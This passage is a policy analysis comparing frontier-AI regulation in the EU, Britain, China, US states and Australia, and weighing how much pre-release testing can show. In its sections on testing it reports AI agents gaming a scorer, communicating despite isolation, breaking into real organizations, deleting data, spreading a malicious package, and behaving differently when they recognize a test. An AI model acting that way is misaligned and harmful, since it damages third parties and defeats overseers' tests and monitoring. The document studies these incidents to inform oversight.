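Legal experts disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that its duties apply mostly to models placed on the EU market, whereas OpenAI's agents ran on models that were not yet on sale. If the act doesn't cover a developer's internal tests, the office will have little power over some of the most dangerous stages of a model's development.

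On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But as of early December, the AI Office doesn't appear to have fined anyone under these rules or ordered changes to a model. So far it has only asked questions, which is not surprising after four months. It's too early to say whether the office would withdraw a popular American model, or what the US government would do if it tried.

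### How European standards give legal duties a technical meaning

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Among other things, these systems must have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". An engineer can't test whether something is appropriate, so the EU relies on standards bodies to work out the details.

The Commission asks for a standard, and a joint committee of two private organizations, CEN and CENELEC, drafts it. Their members are the national standards bodies of European countries, which send experts, many of them from industry, and later comment and vote on the draft. If the Commission is satisfied, it lists the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, which makes it a harmonized standard. A company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators must assume the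 company has met the matching legal duty unless they can show otherwise. A company can use another method, but it must then prove that the method is good enough.

The American regulator set the limit in the mattress rule itself, whereas the EU leaves many such choices to a committee in which the regulated companies have a large presence. The European Commission can refuse to list a weak standard and can write its own specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver.

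The process is also slow. In May 2023 the Commission asked for the AI standards by April 2025, but the committee missed that deadline by a wide margin. The law depends on these standards for its technical content, so the delay is part of why the EU has postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that were already regulated. National governments have been slow too. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point for enforcement (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026).

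General-purpose models don't have harmonized standards yet, so the code of practice is used in their place. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, academics and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code sets deadlines for these reports, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

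Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. The legal duties still apply to Meta, which must show in some other way that it meets them. Colorado's repealed AI law would have given NIST's framework a similar role.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded its AI Security Institute (UK AISI), originally called the AI Safety Institute, in 2023. The institute gets about £66 million a year, roughly eight times as much as NIST's center. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament, the minister for AI said the institute had more than 100 technical specialists, who were testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon and other new models in October 2026.

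The institute depends on developers' goodwill for access to these models. Narayan said officials had spent several weeks working with AI companies and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks, held at a Scottish country house and at the United Nations General Assembly in New York, succeeded, but ministers wouldn't have needed them if the institute had a legal right to see the models. Almost all the leading developers are American or Chinese, so Britain also has less informal influence over them than Washington does.

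The institute's findings have led to improvements, for example in Anthropic's safeguards. But if its testers concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, they could only tell the developer and the government. Britain has at least 13 regulators whose work touches on AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. This is largely deliberate. In April 2026, Narayan told Parliament that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of ..." (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Under this approach, a bank's regulator would oversee the bank's AI. That works for a program that decides on loans, but no regulator would be responsible for a general-purpose model that a criminal could use against any bank.

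Two parliamentary committees have called for a change. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses, published the first report, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, on September 14, 2026. The report points out that regulators can't test AI systems before release or prevent their release. The committee wants a single, independent oversight body, established by law, that could write codes of practice, require transparency and punish wrongdoing. Some uses of AI would be illegal, and other systems with a high risk of violating human rights would need approval in advance.

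This would be a form of licensing, but it might not cover the models that worry NIST's testers. The committee's full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), is mainly about harms such as sexualized deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, and software that flags workers for discipline. A model with expert knowledge of pathogens might not need approval unless the law also classified such knowledge as a human rights risk.

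The second report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), was published on November 18 and deals directly with frontier AI. The committee praises the institute but stresses that it "is not a regulator". It warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee lists ten gaps in British law, including no legal right to examine models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to halt a release. It also thinks that the government, answerable to Parliament, should decide which risks are acceptable. Neither report binds the government.

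The UK government took a smaller step on October 19, when it proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. Smith (2026) explains in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that if an energy company or data center used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. Officials could then inspect the developer, test its models or make it test them, and punish it for refusing. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment more modestly, as a way to understand AI-related security incidents and prevent more of them. Both descriptions could be right, since the clause is broad and the government still has to consult the industry and write detailed rules.

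Smith objects that Britain depends on foreign models and that regulation already delays them, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The research found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. But Britain had no law on frontier AI, so such a law can't explain the 7%. Privacy law and ordinary business decisions are more likely causes. The four-point difference between Britain and the EU is a better rough guide to how the EU's additional rules affect releases, although those rules cover competition as well as AI.

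### China's filing system

China's rules on generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023. They require a security assessment and an official filing for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice covers nearly every chatbot offered to the public. Officials call the process a filing, not a license, but it works much like approval because a company can't legally launch the service until the process is complete.

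A company first tests its own model, or hires someone to do it, and sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. Provincial officials then question the model themselves and pass the application to the CAC's headquarters for a final decision. In 2024 the *Financial Times* described officials testing a model in a company's conference room. One company was given no clear explanation when it failed the first time, and needed months of adjustments to pass. A company that builds an app on someone else's approved model can use a simpler provincial procedure.

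TC260, a standards committee, published the tests in February 2024. They cover 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, the theft of trade secrets and violations of privacy. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.

The model also has to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it shouldn't answer. A model that refused everything would pass that test, so a second sample contains questions the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. They include questions about China's political system, so a chatbot can't pass by refusing to discuss politics. For training data, the committee requires a company to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

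These are pass marks, which neither NIST's framework nor the EU's code of practice has. They were easier to set because the Chinese government knows which political answers it wants. A list of acceptable answers that showed whether a model could help someone build a weapon would be much harder to write. The pass marks are less strict than they look, since a model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000.

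By the end of 2025, the CAC had listed 748 services that had completed the filing, up from 302 a year earlier, and 435 apps that had used the simpler procedure. Compulsory review before launch can therefore handle hundreds of products. But the CAC doesn't publish the number of rejections, so its figures don't show how strict the review is. They are also of little help in estimating how long a careful test for dangerous abilities would take.

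China's system also does little about the dangers that frontier testers look for. The 2024 document mentions long-term risks such as AI that copies itself or helps make biological weapons, but it has no test for them. Z.ai was among the first companies to complete the filing, in August 2023. Three years later, its GLM-5.2 model didn't refuse when NIST's center asked it to build browser attacks. The rules exempt research and services that aren't offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't clearly apply to a company that publishes a model's weights for foreigners to download.

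TC260's tests became a national standard in November 2025. The standard is officially a recommendation, but the CAC uses it to judge applications, so anyone who wants to launch a chatbot has to meet it. American agencies have made NIST's documents binding in a similar way. But NIST is more independent of the agencies that use its work than TC260, which operates under the guidance of the CAC. The CAC decides what it needs the tests for.

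### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It covers developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and most of its duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines using the same thresholds as the FRONTIER Act (50 people and $1 billion). When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved.

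California law requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally about every three months. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. The state's attorney general enforces it and can seek up to $1 million per violation. The EU could fine a developer with a turnover of €40 billion more than a thousand times as much.

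SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own safety plan, but doesn't require it to reach any particular level of safety. If the plan calls for testing each model for biological weapons knowledge before release, and the developer skips the test, the attorney general can sue. This gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. However, a developer can write a vague plan, or weaken its plan later if it publishes the change with a justification.

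The definition of an incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents probably didn't qualify on that ground. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, unless the deception happens during a test designed to provoke it. The break-in would more plausibly count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's code.

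New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, to collect developers' reports and write rules. That office may give New York some expertise of its own, whereas California's reports go to an agency that mostly deals with wildfires and earthquakes.

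The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much stronger than the one Governor Hochul signed. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul negotiated the removal of that rule before signing. The rule would have been hard to enforce, because the attorney general had no testers and would have needed to prove, probably from the developer's own records, that the risk was unreasonable.

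Both states therefore depend on what developers and whistleblowers tell them. The House bills would displace much of the two states' laws, but the FRONTIER Act's verifiers could check what developers say.

### Australia's proposed evaluations

Australia may go further than the US states. Its proposed AI Standards legislation would require frontier AI companies operating there to allow independent evaluations of their models and to notify the government rapidly of incidents (Mills, 2026, *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests*). Parliament had not passed the legislation by mid-November. Officials have argued that voluntary rules are not enough, citing an incident in which an OpenAI agent got into government files linked to an old Medicare data portal.

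Mills's summary describes compulsory access for testers, which Britain's institute lacks, but it does not describe a requirement for approval. The evaluations' effect would depend on who chooses the evaluators and what happens after a bad result. Australia is also a small market for the leading developers, so they could respond to strict demands by releasing their models there late or not at all.

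### Should the tester also be the enforcer?

Britain separates testing from enforcement most clearly, but only because it has a body that tests AI, UK AISI, and none that enforces safety standards. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes keeping UK AISI as an independent technical body that develops testing methods and supports outside assessments. The campaign group ControlAI wants to turn the institute into a regulator that could enforce safety standards.

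The main reason to keep testing and enforcement apart is candor, since Anthropic might not have given British and American testers such generous access if they could also have fined it. A tester that is also the enforcer may be reluctant to admit that it approved a bad model. But a separate enforcer needs technical staff too, because it has to understand the test results well enough to act on them and defend them in court. Those people are scarce, and Britain would have trouble finding enough of them for two agencies.

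The EU's AI Office both evaluates models and enforces the rules, but it can appoint independent experts to do an evaluation, and a scientific panel of outsiders can alert it to dangers. In China, companies do most of the testing, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) repeats some of it, decides whether a model passes and punishes violations. The CAC also guides the committee that writes the tests, so no independent body is in a position to say that the tests are poor or that a model failed for political reasons.

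The AI Office's first months are some evidence that an enforcer can also get voluntary cooperation. It held technical dialogues with developers for a year before it could fine anyone, and it still prefers to start with dialogue. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it documents about the summer's incidents without a formal demand, but the documents weren't good enough, so the office used its powers to ask for more. UK AISI could get the same backing without becoming a regulator if Parliament gave another body the power to demand models on AISI's behalf and act on AISI's findings.

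## How much can a test before release show?

A test can give good grounds for refusing to release a model, but much weaker grounds for permitting it. If a model breaks into a practice network, the testers know that it can, but if it doesn't, they know only that it failed with the prompts, tools and time they gave it. NIST's center and the proposed regulators all depend on such tests. The weakness matters most to a regulator that approves models, because every approval relies on testers not having seen dangerous behavior.

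### What testers fail to draw out

The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers get a model to do and what it can do. Testers narrow it with better prompts, more attempts and extra software tools. But testers are few and have only weeks, while millions of people use a popular model for years, so some users will probably find methods the testers missed.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents, tested Claude Mythos 5 before the model's release in June. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed, and METR concluded that the tasks couldn't provide a bound. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it wanted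 more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to be confident. This expert opinion is useful, but a regulator would have trouble turning it into a pass mark.

Harder tasks would help, but models soon do well on those too. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models could automate research have saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that models' research abilities are also getting harder to measure.

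When tests can't show enough, reviewers must rely on other evidence, such as how much faster a developer's staff work with the model. This evidence is harder to interpret and often commercially sensitive. Anthropic supplied extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check them.

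METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. If experts with inside access can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, a law that depends on it will be hard to apply.

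### Break-ins during testing

In 2026, several models harmed real organizations while their developers were testing them. The largest case was the July attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents, running on several models including an internal one, to work on a hacking benchmark. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

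OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported break-ins at three organizations. In each case Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test and left it connected. Anthropic described the damage in a fuller assessment in September. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

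The third break-in involved an internal research model that Anthropic didn't intend for general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A review that starts when a company prepares to release a model would not have covered this model.

In August Anthropic found a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It had happened in January, the month before the model's release, so the company had sold the model for about six months without knowing about it. Even if an official reviewer had asked in February for every known incident, Anthropic could not have reported this one.

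Anthropic believes that none of the four break-ins would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. That is probably right, but Anthropic also found that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and its audits before release hadn't shown how severe the problem was. It has since added a kind of hacking exercise it had never tried, one that can't be solved within the rules and that mixes signs of a simulation with signs of the real world. The new test should catch a repeat of the same failure, but Anthropic thinks other gaps probably remain.

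Testers switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, and NIST's center often asks developers to do this. But those safeguards might have prevented harm during the test. According to Anthropic, the hacking classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. A law that required more tests of unprotected models would therefore create more opportunities for accidents, unless it also set standards for where and how developers run the tests.

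### Models that recognize a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model might learn something similar without anyone intending it, because developers reward good behavior during training, often in artificial situations that resemble tests.

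METR's (2026) main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was over the possibility that the model could tell when it was being tested. If it could, its good behavior in tests was weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) also points out that when developers report their models' scores on tests of good behavior, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

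A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is. After the break-ins, Anthropic simulated the situation Mythos 5 had been in. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The 30% might therefore mean that they would hurt real people, or that they had recognized a harmless exercise.

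A model's own statements can't settle the matter. Mythos 5 had also repeatedly stated, wrongly, that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the situation was real, the model's behavior hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. A regulator could stop a safe model by blocking a release over the 30% figure, or approve a dangerous one by ignoring it.

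### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose testers can recognize a dangerous failure whenever it happens. They run a model 300 times and see none. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)^n

Statisticians usually find the highest failure rate, p, that is reasonably compatible with a clean record by setting the chance of a clean record to 5% and solving for p. When p is small, the answer is close to 3/n, where n is the number of trials, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 trials, that is 1%. If the model failed 1% of the time, about one in 20 tests of 300 trials would still produce a clean record.

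If a test can only rule out failure rates above 1%, a million uses could still produce about 10,000 failures. The true rate might be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. To rule out rates above one in a million, testers would need three million trials without a failure. That is feasible for short questions that a computer can mark, but the runs in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems each took at least ten hours or so. Three million ten-hour runs, a thousand at a time, would take more than three years.

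The formula also assumes the trials are independent, which is often false. If the 300 trials are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the model always does the same thing on the same task, the testers have only 30 independent results and the bound rises to about 10%. Opus 4.7's break-in consisted of four runs of a single exercise, all attacking the same company. At OpenAI, the agents on the message board were even less independent, because they shared information and gave one another work.

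The trials also need to resemble real use. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found six runs with a break-in, or about one in 23,500. When UK AISI tested Mythos 5 on a hacking challenge, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The second rate is almost 5,000 times the first, and more trials would not close the gap because the two rates measure different things. UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and it counted more kinds of behavior than break-ins.

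Neither figure is a good estimate for ordinary users, who rarely ask a model to carry out a cyberattack. A criminal won't pick requests at random. If one wording in 10,000 gets past the safeguards, a test in which 300 wordings all fail offers little assurance, because the criminal can keep trying until one works and then use it every time.

### Changes after release

A test result also goes out of date. Nguyen and colleagues warn that certification at a single point in time fails for systems that change between measurements. Suppose a reviewer approves a model that only answers questions, and six months later its developer connects it to users' email and bank accounts. A mistake can now send money to a stranger. The model itself hasn't changed, but the earlier test is now a poor guide to the harm it could do.

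Developers also retrain models and adjust their safeguards, for example to reduce needless refusals, and safeguards can stop working as intended without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an 11-month gap in the company's classifiers that the company had previously missed. As a result, it worsened one of its ratings for chemical and biological risks. Testers who had assumed full protection would have underestimated the risk, however good their tests were.

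An approval would have to apply to a particular combination of model, tools and safeguards, and the law would have to define which changes require a new test. Retesting after every change would be impractical for a product that its developer updates every few weeks. But a rule that covered only new models would miss a change in tools, such as giving an existing model access to bank accounts.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

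An outside reviewer can agree that a model is safe enough without accepting the developer's reasons. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with Anthropic that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, which means acting in ways the developer didn't intend.

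The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They thought the report fell far short of what is needed to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples the company left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

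Based on this review, a regulator could reasonably have permitted the July models, but only for a short time. The main reason to think the models were safe was that they weren't very capable, and that reason weakens as models become more capable. If the review's methods can't detect a higher risk, the next report could be just as reassuring even if the risk has risen.

The review was also fairly quick and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, although it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions. For an assessment of Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could edit the published summary.

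METR has still been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that part of an earlier risk report didn't adequately support the company's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. A regulator with compulsory powers could have demanded the missing evidence and published its findings without the company's consent, but it would have had to interpret the evidence with the same immature methods.

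### Safety cases

One response to the weakness of tests is to ask developers for a safety case rather than test results alone. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to explain why its evidence supports the conclusion, and a reviewer can challenge each step.

Anthropic's August report is organized in much this way. The claims in its misalignment section include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that their known misalignment will probably do little harm, and that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely to be widespread in their behavior. The report then argues that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if that last claim were wrong, so the whole argument doesn't depend on any single test.

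Several layers of protection can be weaker than they look if the same problem can defeat more than one of them. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden flaw and a 10% chance that the safeguards would fail to contain it. If those chances are independent, the overall risk is 0.5%. But a model that behaves well when it seems to be observed might get past both the tests and the monitors. If the safeguards would fail half the time against such a model, the risk is 2.5%, five times as high.

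A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had already assumed the Nimrod was safe and had missed serious design flaws. Engineers understood how aircraft catch fire, whereas Cotra, who works at METR, argues that nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system might undermine human control. Cotra also argues that companies don't yet make structured, standardized claims that an outsider could cleanly verify, and thinks the science isn't yet advanced enough to talk of auditing safety cases.

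### Reviews before and after release

Repeated reviews deal best with changes made after a test. A reviewer who returns every few months, or whenever a developer adds a major tool, can replace an old result before it becomes misleading. But METR could make only a preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1 in ten days, so a reviewer would need many more staff to review every leading developer thoroughly this often.

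Monitoring after release can reveal failures that are too rare for a test to find. If a model fails dangerously once in 10,000 uses, 300 trials will most likely show no failures, but a million uses will produce about 100. The evidence also comes from real users, but these failures can harm people, which is a good reason to release a model to a small group first. Developers also can't monitor copies of an open-weight model that run on other people's computers.

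Monitors also make mistakes, so a clean monitoring record, like a clean test, is good evidence only if the monitor was likely to catch a real problem. Monitors are often AI systems themselves, and people can check only a small part of what they flag. When Anthropic tried its monitors on its own break-ins, some would have caught all three main ones and others would have missed at least one. Anthropic's first search for incidents also missed the January case, and the company later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

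Neither repeated reviews nor monitoring of customers would cover a model that stays inside the company. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic had not released its most capable model. The company's August report describes a review that takes place before its staff start using a new model. Outsiders have begun to look at this stage too. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents they used internally.

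A review before internal use could still come too late, because a developer has to run a model to find out what it can do, and the break-ins happened during those runs. A reviewer could instead inspect the test environment before the model runs in it, checking whether the environment can reach the internet, whether agents in separate runs can communicate, and how quickly someone can stop them. The reviewer wouldn't need to know how capable the model is. The inspection would also have to cover outside contractors, since one partner company had built all the exercises in which Anthropic's four break-ins occurred.

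## What would compulsory approval gain, and what would it cost?

Compulsory approval would give a reviewer the chance to stop a dangerous model before it hurt anyone. The public would wait longer for every useful model, and developers would probably face less competition. Whether that is a good trade depends mostly on how permanent the harm could be and how often reviewers would recognize a dangerous model.

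The idea has had some support inside the Trump administration. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was considering letting advanced models be released only once they were "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines Americans can buy. The White House chief of staff soon played the remark down, according to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay opposing the proposal.

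The argument for compulsory approval has four premises: some harms are permanent, developers don't bear all the harm they cause, competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage, and companies can withdraw voluntary access. Critics object to each premise.

### Some harms are permanent

If a bank's model wrongly rejects loan applications, the bank can fix the model and compensate the customers. But nobody can take back a virus once it has begun to spread, or a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. A power that officials can use only after a model is released is of little use against harms like these.

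Critics reply that waiting can also do permanent harm. The essay's main example is beta blockers, a treatment for high blood pressure that reached American patients years after European ones. By the essay's estimate, the delay caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials get the blame when a drug they approved kills someone, but seldom when people die waiting for a drug, so they tend to be too cautious. The essay also notes that AI models often last only 10 to 15 months, so a slow review could use up most of a model's useful life.

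A rough calculation shows what this dispute turns on. A review is worth the delay if

p × r × L > C

where p is the chance that the model would cause a disaster without a review, r is the chance that the review would prevent it, L is the loss from the disaster, and C is the cost of the delay. Suppose the delay costs $1 billion and the disaster would cost $500 billion. If reviewers would prevent half of such disasters, the review is worthwhile when p is above 0.4%. If they would prevent only one in 20, p has to be above 4%. These figures are invented, but they show why a weak test undermines the case for approval even if the danger is real.

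The harm from delay is also easy to overstate, because people can keep using the previous model while they wait. The main exception is cybersecurity, where a bank might badly need the new model to find flaws in its own systems. Giving such users early access would prevent much of that harm.

### Developers don't bear the full cost

A company worth $100 billion that causes a $500 billion disaster can lose at most a fifth of what the disaster costs others. It therefore has too little reason to prevent the disaster, even if its managers are rational.

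Fines have the same limit, and AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that rich technology companies treat them as "a budget line". A drug company that fails to satisfy the FDA can't sell the drug at all. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, add that a company planning more products has a strong reason to behave well, since it will need the same regulator's permission again. This would apply especially to AI developers, whose income depends heavily on their next model.

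One objection to compulsory approval is that it would protect the biggest companies, which can afford lawyers and compliance teams, from startups that can't. Medical devices provide good evidence of this. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) studied types of device that the FDA had moved from its strictest class to a middle one. Patent filings and applications to the FDA rose by 140–315% compared with similar devices, and the number of newcomers rose by 600%. The starting point was very low, though. Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, which responds to an earlier version of the study, gives the increase as 2.3 new devices a year from a base of 0.5.

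Supporters of approval can reply that a law could exempt all but the largest developers. Approval in the strictest device class cost companies $75 million on average, according to a survey that Rogers cites. The FRONTIER Act's audits would begin with companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, so one approval at that price would take at most 7.5% of their spending. But a company that released four models a year would need 12 approvals over three years, which would cost $900 million. The burden on smaller developers would depend more on how often they needed a new review than on the price of each one.

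### Competition punishes caution

Suppose two developers finish similar models on the same day. One spends three more months on tests, and the other signs up the customers in the meantime. Both might prefer that everyone test for three months, but either would lose customers by doing so alone. A rule that binds them both solves this problem.

Compulsory approval wouldn't bind everybody, however. American law can require any company that sells in the United States, including a foreign one, to get approval, as it does for imported drugs. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the government could fine the company or cut off its American customers. For open-weight models, it could forbid American cloud companies and sites like Hugging Face from hosting unapproved weights. That would keep most businesses from using them, but a criminal could still download a copy from a foreign server.

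Carpenter and Ezell suggest that officials could detect the development of large models by the computing power it uses. This works only where cloud companies cooperate, so officials could not monitor foreign data centers without international agreements. They see a hopeful precedent in drug regulation, where European countries once had looser rules than the United States but moved toward the American approach instead of undercutting it. China has less reason than those countries did to follow the United States on AI.

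Approval would mainly delay dangers that open-weight models will eventually bring anyway. NIST's center put the Chinese model GLM-5.2 about four months behind the best American models in hacking. If that gap is typical, blocking an American model would give defenders about four months before a similar ability became available to everyone. That could help if banks and software companies used the time to repair their systems. But if each review took six months, criminals might have the open-weight model before defenders had the approved one.

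A ban on publishing weights could also violate the First Amendment. In the 1990s the government required a license to publish encryption software online, and in 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled that this was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew the ruling to hear the case again, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. Courts haven't settled whether a model's weights count as speech. Compulsory approval therefore probably faces the most legal risk when it applies to publishing weights, which is the hardest kind of release to reverse.

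### Companies can withdraw voluntary access

Developers now show testers their unreleased models by choice, and British ministers have already had to negotiate to keep that access. A legal right to access would be more secure, but it could make developers less candid with testers, and that candor made the voluntary work useful.

Drug companies' experience suggests that this fear is only partly right. They give the FDA enormous files of trial data because they can't sell anything otherwise, but they are much less diligent once they have approval. For drugs approved in 2008, Carpenter and Ezell report that companies had completed only 26 of the 85 further studies they had committed to five years later. A regulator that relied on promises of later tests would need a way to suspend its approval.

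The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the current arrangement is no longer voluntary. After the government forced Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June, any company that refused tests had reason to fear retaliation. Cato calls this "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse in some ways than a formal one, because the government publishes no criteria and companies have no proper way to appeal.

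Cato still opposes an FDA for AI. It expects that large companies would gain influence over the regulator and that presidents would use approval to punish companies they dislike, which is especially worrying for a product that generates speech. It wants Congress to pass a law limited to significant risks, with clear checks on officials. Its analyst Juan Londoño has been more favorable to industry self-regulation. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026) calls the companies' voluntary agreement with the White House "in many ways a positive step". *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londoño, 2026) argues that a federal law could help both consumers and industry, but only if it replaces the patchwork of state rules.

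A licensing law with public criteria, deadlines and appeals would address Cato's complaints about process but not the worry about political punishment, since the president could probably dismiss whoever ran the system.

### Can the rules keep up?

Even if all four premises are true, approval could still fail if reviewers test for the wrong things. In the Washington Examiner, Londono warns against "rigid rules that could smother a fast-moving technology" before people understand its benefits. According to a Lawfare commentary, rules introduced as experiments tend to become permanent.

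Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk is perhaps the greatest obstacle to an FDA for AI. Drug reviewers know that a new medicine might damage the liver and have standard ways to measure the damage, while AI reviewers would have to look for harms that may never have happened.

The AI Now Institute replies that approval helped create the science of drugs. Companies studied how their products worked because they needed the evidence to sell them. But this took decades. The first federal drug law, in 1906, let officials remove bad drugs but not block new ones. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and from 1962 companies had to prove that their drugs worked. Carpenter and Ezell also favor learning gradually, but they concede that with AI the worst harm might come before the lessons are learned.

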